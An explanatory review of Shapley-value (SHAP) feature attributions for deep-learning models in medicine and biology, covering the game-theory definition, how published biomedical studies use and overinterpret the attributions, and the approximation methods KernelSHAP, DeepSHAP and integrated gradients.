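# Shapley-value explanations of deep learning in medicine and biology, and how reliable they are

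## What a Shapley-value explanation is

A Shapley-value explanation divides one prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs. Each input receives a number, its attribution, which is positive if the input raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Biomedical researchers apply it to models that predict disease from gene activity, protein binding from a stretch of DNA, or a diagnosis from a chest X-ray or a heart trace. They often also treat the inputs with the largest attributions as clues to the disease itself.

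Many of these models are deep networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps with internal weights, often millions of them. A computer adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of training examples. Such a network may predict well from thousands of inputs, usually called features, but nobody can tell which features it relied on by looking through the weights. Linear models are easier to interpret because they multiply each feature by a fixed coefficient and add up the products, so a reader can take each feature's part straight from the formula. However, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, crediting a feature with its coefficient times its value amounts to comparing the patient with somebody whose value is zero. That comparison makes little sense for blood pressure, which is never zero in a living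 patient. Every attribution involves some such comparison, whether or not the user has thought about it.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) wrote in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that explanations help users trust a model to the right degree, show how to improve it, and support understanding of the process it models. The last of these aims concerns the world rather than the model, and in medicine it can matter more than the other two. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) hold in *Explainable AI for Trees* that the patterns a medical model uncovers are often more important than its accuracy.

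### Players, coalitions and orders

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the underlying idea in 1953. He considered a set of players who can earn something by working together. Any subset of the players, including none or all of them, is a coalition, and a value function $v(S)$ gives the earnings of each coalition $S$. Chen and colleagues use the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. Each employee's contribution depends on who else is there, which makes it hard to decide what to pay them. For example, a second translator adds little when the first is at work but much more when the first is ill.

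Shapley's solution was to imagine the players arriving one at a time in random order, with every order equally likely, and to credit each player with the rise in earnings when that player arrives. A player's Shapley value is the average of that credit over all orders. Shapley later described this value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms at random (*The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, 1967).

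To explain a prediction, one treats the features as the players and the model's output for one patient as the earnings. A feature is present when the model receives the patient's actual value for it. Absence is harder to define, because a network cannot run with a blank where a number should be. The value function therefore needs a rule for filling the gaps, usually with values from a set of reference examples, the background data. With lactate as the only known feature, for instance, one might take many background patients, overwrite their lactate with this patient's, and average the model's outputs. Different filling rules give different attributions, but the rest of the definition is the same for all of them:

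$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $D$ is the set of all $d$ features, $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, and the sum runs over every coalition $S$ that lacks $i$. The bracketed term is the change in the model's output when $i$ joins $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features before $i$, $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it, and $d!$ orders in total. The formula therefore averages the change in output over all orders, grouping together those that have the same features before $i$.

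### Lactate and age

A hypothetical model estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital from two features, age and the blood level of lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues run short of oxygen. For one patient, the model outputs 0.10 with neither feature known, 0.30 with only lactate known, 0.20 with only age known, and 0.60 with both known. The features can be added in two orders.

| Order of arrival | Lactate adds | Age adds | Total |
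|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then age | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Age, then lactate | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

If lactate is added first, it raises the output from 0.10 to 0.30, and age then raises it to 0.60. If age is added first, it raises the output from 0.10 to 0.20, and lactate then raises it to 0.60. Lactate's attribution is the average of its two contributions, 0.20 and 0.40, which is 0.30. Age's is the average of 0.30 and 0.10, which is 0.20. The two attributions sum to 0.50, the total increase from 0.10 to 0.60.

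Another way to get the same numbers is to separate what each value adds on its own from what the two add together. On its own, lactate adds 0.20 and age adds 0.10. The remaining 0.20 of the rise appears only when the model has both values, presumably because high lactate in an old patient is worse than either fact alone would suggest. The Shapley value splits this joint part equally, 0.10 to each. A reader who sees only "lactate: 0.30" cannot tell how much of it depends on the patient's age. To show this, *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) proposed separate interaction values, which here would be 0.20 for lactate alone, 0.10 for age alone and 0.20 for the pair.

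In the same paper, researchers tested whether people find an even split natural. They showed 34 online workers a small decision tree for disease risk, in which a person with both fever and cough had a risk of 80 against an average of 20, and asked them to divide the 60-point difference between the two symptoms. The most popular answer was 30 points each. An older method for tree models, which follows only the order in which the tree tests the features, would have given 20 to fever and 40 to cough, although the two symptoms play identical roles in the model. The study is modest evidence that averaging over orders matches people's sense of fairness in a two-symptom case. It does not show whether people understand attributions for a network with thousands of inputs.

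### The properties

Four properties make the Shapley value attractive, and users of the method appeal to them constantly.

Completeness, also called efficiency or local accuracy, means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction on the background data. The table shows why it holds. In any order, the steps lead from the starting output to the final one, so they add up to the same total, and the averaged steps do too. Completeness is useful for checking the total, but it is weak evidence that the split is correct, because an explanation that gave lactate and age 0.25 each would also satisfy it.

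Symmetry requires equal attributions for two features that make the same difference to every coalition, and the null player property gives zero to a feature that never makes any difference. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) illustrates both with a parliament of 100 seats that needs 51 votes to pass a law. Two parties hold 46 seats each, one holds 5, and three hold a single seat each. Any two of the three larger parties form a majority, and no single-seat party can ever turn a losing coalition into a winning one. The party with 5 seats therefore gets the same Shapley value as the parties with 46, one third each, and the single-seat parties get zero. Similarly, a feature's attribution depends on the difference it makes to the output, and a large input value does not by itself lead to a large attribution.

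Linearity means that when two games are added together, their attributions add too. If a laboratory averages the outputs of two networks, the attributions for the combined model are the averages of the attributions for each network, provided that the same filling rule applies to both. Serrano considers linearity the least morally appealing of the four properties, more a mathematical convenience than a principle of fairness. Shapley proved that no other rule for dividing up a given value function has all four properties.

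The definition does not specify the players, which can be single inputs or groups of inputs. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, treat whole video frames and whole words as players, and van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, illustrates the definition with an image of 256 by 256 pixels cut into four blocks. Each additional player doubles the number of coalitions, so the four blocks make 16, while the 65,536 separate pixels would make 2 to the power of 65,536. This growth means exact values are still infeasible to compute for most networks, as Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Verified SHAP*, so practical work relies on approximations.

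### From Shapley to SHAP

For decades the Shapley value was used mainly in economics and political science, to measure things like the power of parties in a parliament. Statisticians then adapted it to linear regression with correlated predictors. Their version, Shapley regression values, required fitting a new model for every subset of the features. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko avoided the refitting by keeping one model and filling in the missing features with samples from the training data. They also evaluated only a sample of the subsets. Quantitative Input Influence, developed independently, uses nearly the same procedure.

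Meanwhile, other researchers were developing explanation methods with no apparent link to game theory. LIME fits a simple model to a complicated one near a single prediction. DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference input backwards through a deep network. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) noticed that the explanations from current methods had a common form, a sum of one term per feature. A year later they showed this for six methods, including LIME, DeepLIFT and the three Shapley methods just described, and argued that within this family only Shapley values have a short list of desirable properties. Van Batenburg has since found that the list must also include symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee had thought redundant. They named their framework SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations, and released software under the same name.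 By October 2025 their paper had more than 29,000 citations.

### One patient or many

The 0.30 for lactate is a local explanation because it applies to one patient. Another patient, with normal lactate, would get a different value from the same model, quite possibly a negative one. Global explanations describe a model's behaviour over a whole data set. Researchers commonly compute them by averaging the absolute values of each feature's local attributions across all patients, so that positive and negative values do not cancel. Papers usually show the result as a bar chart.

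Bar charts of each feature's average effect hide how that effect varies between patients. Suppose that among 1,000 patients, one feature shifts everyone's predicted risk by 0.02, while another shifts it by 0.40 for 50 patients and has no effect on the other 950. Both features get a bar of length 0.02, though a doctor would want to treat them very differently.

The summary plot, or beeswarm plot, shows each person's individual Shapley values. Each row is a feature, with the largest overall effect at the top, and each dot in the row is one person. A dot to the right of zero means that the feature raised the prediction for that person, and the distance from zero shows by how much. The colour shows the person's value for the feature, from blue for low to red for high, and dots pile up where many people have similar attributions. If the red dots are on the right and the blue ones on the left,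 high values of the feature go with high predictions. If most dots crowd around zero and a thin tail stretches to the right, the feature has little effect for most people but greatly raises the prediction for a few.

Lundberg and colleagues drew such a plot in 2018 for a tree-based model of mortality, using data on 9,932 Americans whom a national health study had followed for up to 20 years. Age was in the top row, with a smooth change of colour from left to right. Systolic blood pressure had a large effect only for the minority in whom it was high. Plotting each person's blood pressure against its attribution also showed that the same high reading raised the predicted risk more in young people than in old ones. This is the same kind of joint effect as the one between lactate and age, and it appears as vertical scatter among people with equal blood pressure.

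In the 2019 study, with 14,407 people and 79 features, Lundberg and colleagues found that the long tails of rare effects always stretched towards higher risk. They inferred that an out-of-range measurement can shorten a life in many ways, while hardly anything comparable extends one far beyond the usual span. That may well be right, but the dots show the model's outputs, which are not direct evidence of what shortens or extends people's lives.

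### Faithful, stable, true of the biology

An explanation can be judged on its faithfulness, stability and biological truth. It is faithful if the output of the particular network being explained, with its current weights, depends on the features the explanation ranks highly. It is stable if it stays similar when the network is retrained, for example on the same data but from a different random starting point. It is biologically true if the features have the role in the patient or cell that the explanation suggests.

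An explanation can be faithful to its network without being stable across training runs or identifying the cause of a disease. For example, two genes, A and B, might always be switched on together, in half of all patients, with A causing a disease and B having no effect on it. One training run produces a network that outputs a risk of 0.8 when A is on and 0.2 when it is off, and ignores B. A second run produces a network that uses B in the same way and ignores A. Both predict equally well, since no patient in the data has one gene on without the other. For a patient with both genes on, the prediction is 0.8 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.3 to divide between the genes. If the calculation fills in each unknown gene without regard to the known one, the first network's explanation gives all 0.3 to A, and the second network's gives it all to B. Each explanation is faithful to its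 own network, but the explanation changes between runs, and only the first one names the gene that causes the disease. A researcher who had trained only one network would see no sign of a problem.

Stability doesn't guarantee that an explanation is biologically true either. For example, a hospital may X-ray its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that prints a marker in the corner of the image. Every network trained on these images may learn to rely on the marker, and every faithful explanation will then highlight it. A shortcut is a feature like this marker, which predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

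Researchers rarely know the true causes of an outcome in real data, so Lundberg and colleagues simulated one. They kept the features of the people in the mortality data but generated the outcome from age and body mass index alone, and made the effect of body mass index increasingly curved. Even moderate curvature led a linear model to put weight on features that had played no part in the outcome. An explanation that lists those features correctly describes the linear model, but the features are not causes of the outcome. Test accuracy did not reliably reveal the problem, because a linear model could put weight on irrelevant features and still be as accurate as a better-suited model.

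What an attribution means matters more when it is used to choose a treatment. Chen and colleagues note that, under the common filling rule that ignores links between known and unknown features, an attribution has a causal meaning, but only for the number that enters the model. Overwriting the lactate value in the computer changes the predicted risk. This doesn't show whether a drug that lowers lactate would help the patient, since high lactate may be a sign of failing circulation, which the drug might leave unchanged.

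The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a poor approximation produces a heat map (the attributions laid over the image) that highlights the lungs, although the network depends on the marker in the corner. A radiologist would probably approve of the map because it matches what experts believe about where pneumonia shows. This match is called plausibility. But the map would still be wrong about the network, which might fail at a hospital whose machine prints no marker.

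## How biomedical studies use these explanations and what they report

Researchers draw conclusions of very different strength from the same bar charts and heat maps. If lactate came out at the top of a mortality model's ranking, the researchers could make any of these claims:

| Claim | What they might write | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model used this feature | Lactate raised this patient's predicted risk | A faithful explanation |
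| The model is sound | The model relies on lactate, as doctors do, and not on quirks of the data | Faithful explanations for many patients, and a search for shortcuts |
| The feature is a biomarker | Lactate helps to identify patients at risk | Lactate predicts death in new patients and at other hospitals |
| The feature is part of the mechanism | The process that raises lactate contributes to death | Changing that process changes how many patients die |

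The claims in the table get stronger from top to bottom, starting with a claim about a calculation and ending with one about what happens in the body. A Shapley value can directly support only the claim in the top row, but published papers often go on to make the stronger claims without acknowledging the change.

### What the model used

You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Multimodal Deep Learning Integrating Imaging and Clinical Data*, trained a network to detect oral potentially malignant disorders, mouth lesions that can develop into cancer. The network receives an ordinary photograph of a spot in the mouth, a second photograph showing the tissue's natural fluorescence, and the answers to 23 yes-or-no questions about the patient's symptoms and habits. They collected 2,650 pairs of photographs from 667 people. They used SHAP to divide each prediction among the two photographs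 and the questions, with a sample of the training data as background, but did not name the SHAP variant.

For one patient with a disorder, the ordinary photograph lowered the predicted probability and the fluorescence photograph raised it. The questionnaire decided the prediction, although its attribution was the smallest of the three. You et al. suggest that a conflict like this could prompt a clinician to take more pictures. This use only requires the attributions to be faithful to the network. However, the network was right in all three cases they worked through, so these cases don't show whether attributions would help a clinician catch a mistake.

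Across all patients, the question about tobacco use influenced the network more than any other. The researchers took this as a sign that the network's decisions are biologically plausible, because it agrees with the epidemiology of oral cancer. They also proposed using the ranking to choose which questions to ask. But a single specialist made the reference diagnoses, considering risk factors and medical history as well as the mouth's appearance. If the specialist gave weight to smoking, a network trained on those diagnoses would learn to do so too. Tobacco's high rank may therefore partly reflect the specialist's habits. You and colleagues caution that SHAP does not establish causes, and that its reliability depends on the background data and the model's stability.

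*Transformation of Biological Networks into Images via Semantic Cartography for Visual Interpretation* (Mostafa, Xing and Islam, 2025) describes a network that predicts in which of 54 human tissues a gene is most active. For each gene, the network receives small images that encode the gene's place in a map of protein interactions and its average activity in each of the 54 tissues. The researchers chose the correct answer from these averages alone, by taking the tissue with the highest one, so a program that picks the largest of the 54 numbers would solve the task. The network reached an accuracy of 83.2%, far above the 45.3% of the best competing network but below what that simple rule would achieve.

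SHAP (again with no variant named) mostly gave the largest attributions to the matching tissue, such as activity in the aorta for genes labeled "aorta". This is a reasonable sanity check of the attributions, since they went to the input that defines the answer. Mostafa and colleagues go further and conclude that the network's arrangement of proteins recovers the body's major physiological systems, but the labels already contained most of that structure.

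The researchers' interpretation of the smaller attributions is more doubtful. In a second data set, for genes most active in the testis, activity in the ovary, the cerebellum and immune tissues also received positive attributions. The researchers explained this by citing published links between the reproductive system, the immune system and the brain. Biologists have reported links between so many pairs of tissues that almost any attribution could be explained this way afterwards. To test their interpretation, the researchers could have predicted in advance, for example, that the ovary would matter and the stomach would not.

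### Whether the model is sound

In *DFU-GCNet*, Bhuiyan, Rahman and colleagues (2026) present a network of the same name that tells diabetic foot ulcers from healthy skin. They trained and tested it on 1,055 small patches from photographs taken with phones and tablets at a hospital in Iraq, and it classified 97.16% of the test patches correctly. To explain its decisions, they used GradientExplainer, a SHAP routine that estimates attributions from how sensitive the output is to each pixel. They also used LIME and Grad-CAM++, which marks the image regions behind the strongest signals in the network's late layers.

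The researchers concluded from the resulting maps that the network "focuses strictly on lesion boundaries" and "consistently ignores irrelevant background artifacts". These claims are about the network's general behavior, but the evidence is a set of example images that the researchers judged by eye. They did not count how often the attributions fell on the wound, compare the maps with outlines drawn by a clinician, or change the background to see whether the prediction moved. The patches also show mostly skin, so there is little background to ignore. Of the 1,055 patches, 543 show healthy skin with no wound to highlight, and it is unclear what a good map of these would look like.

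Bhuiyan and colleagues tested the network itself more thoroughly. When they added strong random noise to the images, accuracy was still 96.68%, which they reasonably took to mean that the network does not rely too heavily on fragile fine detail. When they altered each pixel slightly in the direction most likely to cause a mistake, accuracy was 96.21%, and they concluded that the network had learned medically relevant structures. The test does not establish this. If the ulcer photographs happened to be much darker than the others, a network that relied on brightness could pass both tests, because neither changes a picture's overall brightness very much.

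Finding a fault with heat maps is generally easier than ruling one out. A single faithful map that highlights a hospital's marker in the corner of an image reveals a shortcut, and researchers have used attribution maps this way on COVID-19 X-ray networks. A few dozen maps without a visible fault are much weaker evidence that the network has none, especially for faults such as reliance on brightness or image quality, which have no location in the picture.

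### From important features to biomarkers

Zahedipour, Saniee Abadeh and Shojaei (2026), in *Alzheimer's disease prediction via an explainable CNN using genetic algorithm and SHAP*, wanted a list of brain regions, because a brain scan contains so many points that a ranking of single points would mean little to a doctor. They trained a network on 140 magnetic resonance scans, half from people with Alzheimer's disease and half from healthy people. Each scan was a cube of 80 by 80 by 80 points. They then computed attributions with DeepSHAP, a fast approximation based on DeepLIFT.

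To score regions instead of individual points, they divided the brain into 96 regions with a standard atlas. They summed the positive attributions in each region, then divided the sum by the number of points in the region and by the region's largest attribution. Because they left out negative attributions, a region whose large positive and negative values almost cancel can still get a high score. The scores are no longer Shapley values and don't add up to the prediction.

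The researchers then used the scores as the starting point for a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines and alters candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. Each candidate was a mask that hides part of the brain. The search selected for masks that left few regions visible but still let the network classify the scans correctly. The researchers ran it twice with different cut-offs for the scores, and 11 regions came up in both runs. They call these a trustworthy list of regions crucial for an accurate diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, which is a claim about biomarkers, the measurable signs doctors use to recognise a disease.

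The first of their two checks was accuracy on masked scans, which was 85% on the test data in one run and 84% in the other. Each figure applies to the regions from one search, not to the 11 regions that the two searches share. The test data made up only 15% of the 140 scans, or 21 scans, so a single scan changes the accuracy by almost five percentage points. More importantly, an earlier search by members of the same group started from random masks, without SHAP, and ended with 41 regions and the same test accuracy of 85%. It seems that quite different sets of regions contain enough information for the diagnosis. If so, good accuracy with one set does not mean that the regions in it are crucial.

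The other check was agreement with earlier publications, which the researchers list next to each region and some of which are their own. The only reference for the left frontal pole leads to a paper on fluid in retinal scans, presumably because of a numbering error. Even with correct references, the agreement would be hard to interpret, because Alzheimer's disease affects many parts of the brain and many studies have linked it to a large share of the 96 regions. To show that the match is better than chance, the researchers would have needed to count how many of the 85 rejected regions also have support in the literature.

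Similar problems arise in cancer research that combines several kinds of molecular measurements, such as genes, RNA and proteins. Nativel, Dandou and colleagues (2026) review these multi-omics models in *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology* and warn that the public databases behind many of them have limited diversity, few recorded events and a mixture of measurement techniques. They also discuss batch effects, which are differences caused by how and when a laboratory processed the samples. If a hospital with sicker patients also processed its samples differently, a network could predict survival from the molecules that the processing affected. Those molecules would get high attributions and would look like biomarkers until someone measured them in samples from other hospitals.

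### From important features to mechanisms

Anticancer peptides are short chains of amino acids that can kill cancer cells. In *ACPred-BMF*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built a network that predicts whether a peptide has this effect. For each amino acid in the chain, the network receives 20 numbers that identify it and 16 that describe chemical properties such as weight and charge. The network correctly classified 93.56% of test peptides as either anticancer or random.

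Han and colleagues ranked the chemical properties with the SHAP software but don't say which routine they used. Negative charge came first, and peptides with less of it got higher predictions. pKa, which measures how readily a chemical group gives up a hydrogen ion, came second. Aromaticity, the presence of a certain kind of ring-shaped group, came fifth. They concluded that the ranking agrees with existing research and helps explain how anticancer peptides work.

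The finding about charge is probably right, because cancer cells carry negatively charged molecules on their surface, and positively charged peptides can attach to them and break the cell membrane. But researchers knew this before anyone trained the network, and the attributions add less evidence for it than they seem to. Han and colleagues cite an earlier study that reported that anticancer peptides are rich in positively charged and aromatic amino acids. They also trained their network on the peptides that study had collected, so the agreement may only mean that two analyses of much the same peptides found the same pattern.

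The high rank of pKa is also less informative than it looks. The researchers' table has no pKa value for 13 of the 20 amino acids, so these were set to zero. The two highest values belong to arginine and lysine, which are both positively charged. Much of the credit given to pKa could therefore reflect charge, and the two features may be one clue to the mechanism rather than two.

The choice of comparison also affects what an explanation shows. Anticancer peptides belong to a larger group of peptides that kill microbes, so a network can separate them from random peptides by recognising features of the whole group, even if those features have nothing to do with cancer. Han and colleagues trained a second network on the harder task of telling anticancer peptides from other antimicrobial ones, and its accuracy was only 80.81%. They mainly explained the network for the easier task, reasoning that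 the contrast with random peptides would show the main features more clearly. It probably does, but the features that distinguish anticancer peptides from random ones may not be the ones that kill cancer cells.

Other researchers look for mechanisms from the start and choose their inputs to suit. DEcode-tree is a later relative of DEcode, a deep-learning model that predicts differences in gene activity. Its developers used it in *The YTHDF proteins modulate Alzheimer's disease-associated brain gene signatures* to predict which genes' activity changes with the speed of cognitive decline, based on brain samples from 761 people. The model's inputs include a gene's binding sites for 833 transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on or off), 172 proteins that bind to RNA and 217 microRNAs (short RNA molecules that regulate genes). Ranking these inputs by importance therefore gives a list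 of candidate regulators.

The developers tested the model on genes it had not seen during training, and argued that it can therefore discover general principles of regulation instead of memorising individual genes. This tests the predictions rigorously but the ranking only indirectly. If two proteins bind to largely the same genes, a model could rely on the wrong one and still predict new genes nearly as well.

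### Patient records and tree models

SHAP has become the standard explanation method in research on patient records, though mostly for models made of decision trees. Caterson, Lewin and Williamson (2024), in *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research*, reviewed 76 papers from February 2017 to June 2023 and found that 63 (83%) used SHAP and eight used LIME. Most papers tried several kinds of model. XGBoost, which adds up many small trees, appeared in 51 papers, and random forests, which average many trees, appeared in 50. The use of general-purpose explanation methods like SHAP and LIME grew quickly, since an earlier review covering 2009 to 2019 had found only five papers that used them.

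The 83% figure covers only studies that used tables of patient data. Caterson and colleagues excluded images, genetics, text and sensor recordings, as well as papers whose only explanation method was specific to one type of model, such as neural networks. Most of the papers they reviewed presented interpretation as a way to reason about causes. This was especially common for COVID-19, when doctors still knew little about the disease. Researchers thus often wanted SHAP to support causal claims when they had little other knowledge to check them against.

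*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies, published up to April 2026, of intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of these, 64 included some form of explanation, most often SHAP. The main model was tree-based in 56 studies, with 44 using boosted trees such as XGBoost and 12 using a random forest or another combination of trees. Only six mainly used deep learning, including networks that process a patient's measurements as a sequence over time. An explanation of such a network may have to divide the prediction among hours as well as among measurements.

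The explanations in these sepsis studies usually ranked features across all patients. Few researchers connected the rankings to a treatment decision or examined whether they changed what clinicians did. The features highlighted most often included age, lactate, signs of organ failure and the use of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). However, 69 of the 75 studies used data from MIMIC, a family of public intensive-care databases, and Mazza and colleagues warn that the patient populations may overlap. The agreement between studies may therefore largely reflect repeated analysis of the same patients rather than independent confirmation.

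Doctors give vasopressors to patients with dangerously low blood pressure, so these drugs, like lactate, may rank high only because they reflect how ill the patients are. Someone who read the ranking as a list of causes might withhold the drugs from patients who need them.

### How researchers check their explanations

In genomics, *Position* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) surveyed 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025 and found that 86% used only one interpretation method, without comparing it with others or explaining the choice. Nearly half judged by eye whether the result made sense. Most of the rest used indirect evidence, such as existing maps of where proteins bind to DNA, or simplified artificial data. Only 2.81% of the papers, about 100, included laboratory experiments to test what the interpretation suggested.

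These numbers cover much more than Shapley values. The search picked up abstracts that combined a term such as "interpretability", "feature importance", "attention mechanism" or "SHAP" with a biological term and a machine-learning term, so it also included tree models and work on proteins. Zhou and colleagues do not report separate figures for SHAP, so SHAP users may check their results more or less often than average.

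The researchers used a language model to extract the information from the full text of each paper, guided by ten examples they had prepared by hand. One of them then checked a random sample of 100 papers and agreed with 98% of the model's answers. This is good support for the common findings, such as the 86% with a single method, but weaker support for the 2.81% with laboratory experiments. A sample of 100 would contain about three such papers, too few to show how often the model misses one. Laboratory tests would still be rare even if the true share were twice as high.

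Zhou and colleagues also found that most papers presented only one to three successful examples, in which the interpretation matched known biology. The researchers typically did not report whether they had looked at other examples or whether any had failed. Without the total number examined, readers cannot tell how often a method succeeds. If a method matched known biology in one DNA sequence out of 20, a researcher who looked at 60 sequences would still find about three good examples. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran their own audit on models of protein binding, in which they scored every sequence with a known binding site instead of choosing examples.

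## How the values are computed for deep networks and how close they come to the exact ones

An exact Shapley value requires the model's output for every coalition, and $n$ features form $2^n$ coalitions. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm*, computed exact values for a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features. Each explanation took 262,144 runs of the network. They put the practical limit at 20 to 25 features, but the brain scans that Zahedipour and colleagues explained with DeepSHAP contain 512,000 points each. Averaging over 1,000 background patients takes 1,000 runs per coalition instead of one.

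Researchers therefore approximate Shapley values for deep networks. Some methods are slow but get closer to the exact values the longer they run, while faster methods have an error that more computing doesn't remove.

### Sampling orders and coalitions

Shapley sampling averages over a random selection of orders instead of all of them. For each draw, the program picks a background patient and a random order of the features. It then replaces the background patient's values with those of the patient being explained, one feature at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. Each feature's average change has no systematic error, and its random error halves each time the number of draws quadruples.

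With many features, the random error can take a long time to shrink. Ancona and colleagues used sampling to get near-exact values for a network that recognises short patterns in DNA sequences of 200 letters. They ran about 800,000 iterations for each of 50 sequences, which took 45 minutes in all. They needed about four hours for 50 images of handwritten digits, each with only 784 pixels.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with the SHAP framework, replaces the averaging with a regression. The program switches combinations of features on and off and fits a simple sum to the resulting outputs:

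$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and the fitted coefficients $\phi_i$ are the attributions. An ordinary regression would not generally produce Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression does produce them if each coalition has the weight

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of features present. With four features, for example, coalitions of one or three features have a weight of 0.25 and coalitions of two have a weight of 0.125. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so the fitted sum must match the output exactly in both cases. This guarantees completeness.

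The earlier example with lactate and age shows how the regression works. The fitted output must be 0.10 with neither feature and 0.60 with both, so the two attributions must add up to 0.50. The other two coalitions, lactate alone (output 0.30) and age alone (0.20), have equal weight. Attributions of 0.30 for lactate and 0.20 for age give fitted outputs of 0.40 and 0.30. Both are too high by 0.10, but any other split of the 0.50 has a larger total squared error. The regression therefore gives the same values as averaging over the two orders.

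KernelSHAP gives exact values if it evaluates every coalition, but in practice it evaluates a random sample, so the attributions vary from run to run. Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer model evaluations than Shapley sampling for two decision trees, but Ancona and colleagues found it less accurate than plain sampling for the digit-recognition network. Some versions push small attributions towards zero, which reduces the number of model evaluations but introduces a systematic error.

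### DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP

Sampling and KernelSHAP use only a model's outputs, so they work for any model. DeepLIFT is much faster because it uses the network's internal weights and needs only one backward pass for each reference input. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, 2017) designed it to avoid a weakness of gradients, which measure how much the output changes in response to a tiny change in each input.

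Suppose a network detects a motif, a short DNA pattern that a particular protein binds to, and a sequence contains two copies. If one copy is enough for the maximum output, a small change to either copy has no effect, and the gradient is zero for both. DeepLIFT instead compares the sequence with a reference that contains neither copy, and gives each copy half the difference in output.

For every unit in the network, DeepLIFT records the difference $\Delta$ between its value for the actual input and its value for the reference. If $C$ is the part of a unit's difference $\Delta t$ that comes from an input difference $\Delta x$, the multiplier is $m(x, t) = C/\Delta x$. It works like a slope, but over the whole distance from the reference to the input. Multipliers combine from layer to layer:

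$$m(x_i, z) = \sum_j m(x_i, y_j)\; m(y_j, z)$$

In this formula, $x_i$ is an input, the $y_j$ are units in the layer above it, and $z$ is the output. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. Many networks contain ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. The Rescale rule sets a ReLU's multiplier to the change in its output divided by the change in its input. The program works backwards from the output to find each input feature's multiplier, then multiplies it by that feature's difference from the reference.

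The Rescale rule can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose a network predicts how much of a complex forms from two proteins, A and B, when each complex needs one unit of both. The output is the smaller of the two amounts. The reference is zero for both proteins, and with 3 units of A and 1 of B, the output is 1. Neither protein has any effect without the other, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

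The network could compute the smaller amount by subtracting the surplus of A over B from A. A ReLU would receive the surplus, which is 2, and pass it on unchanged, so its multiplier is 1. A contributes 3 to the output directly and minus 3 through the surplus, so its attribution is 0, while B gets 1. A biologist would conclude that the prediction did not depend on protein A, although the predicted amount would be zero without A.

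Shrikumar and colleagues added a rule called RevealCancel to address this problem. It separates the positive and negative contributions to a unit and averages their effects over the two orders in which they could be added. In the protein example, it gives the correct values, 0.5 and 0.5. However, it takes more computing and is still an approximation in larger networks.

DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT. Lundberg and Lee's original version compared each input with a single reference, the average of all inputs. In *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) instead compared the input with each background example separately and averaged the results. They proved that averaging exact Shapley values for single references gives the exact value for the whole background. DeepSHAP is still approximate because it only approximates the values for each reference.

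The method is approximate because it treats each layer separately and multiplies the results, which Ancona and colleagues point out is not generally valid for Shapley values. Checking for completeness would not reveal the error in the protein example, since 0 and 1 have the same total as 0.5 and 0.5. Ancona and colleagues also note that DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that produce identical outputs for every input but compute them differently.

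DeepSHAP's main advantage is speed. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) report in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* that DeepSHAP was about ten times as fast as methods that use only the model's outputs.

### Integrated and expected gradients

Integrated gradients also use a reference input, usually called a baseline, but they follow the network's output along the way from the baseline to the actual input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined the attribution of feature $i$ as

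$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $x$ is the input, $x'$ is the baseline and $f$ is the network. As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, all features move together in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual ones. The program measures the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line, averages it, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has moved. The attributions add up to the difference in output between input and baseline, apart from a small numerical error.

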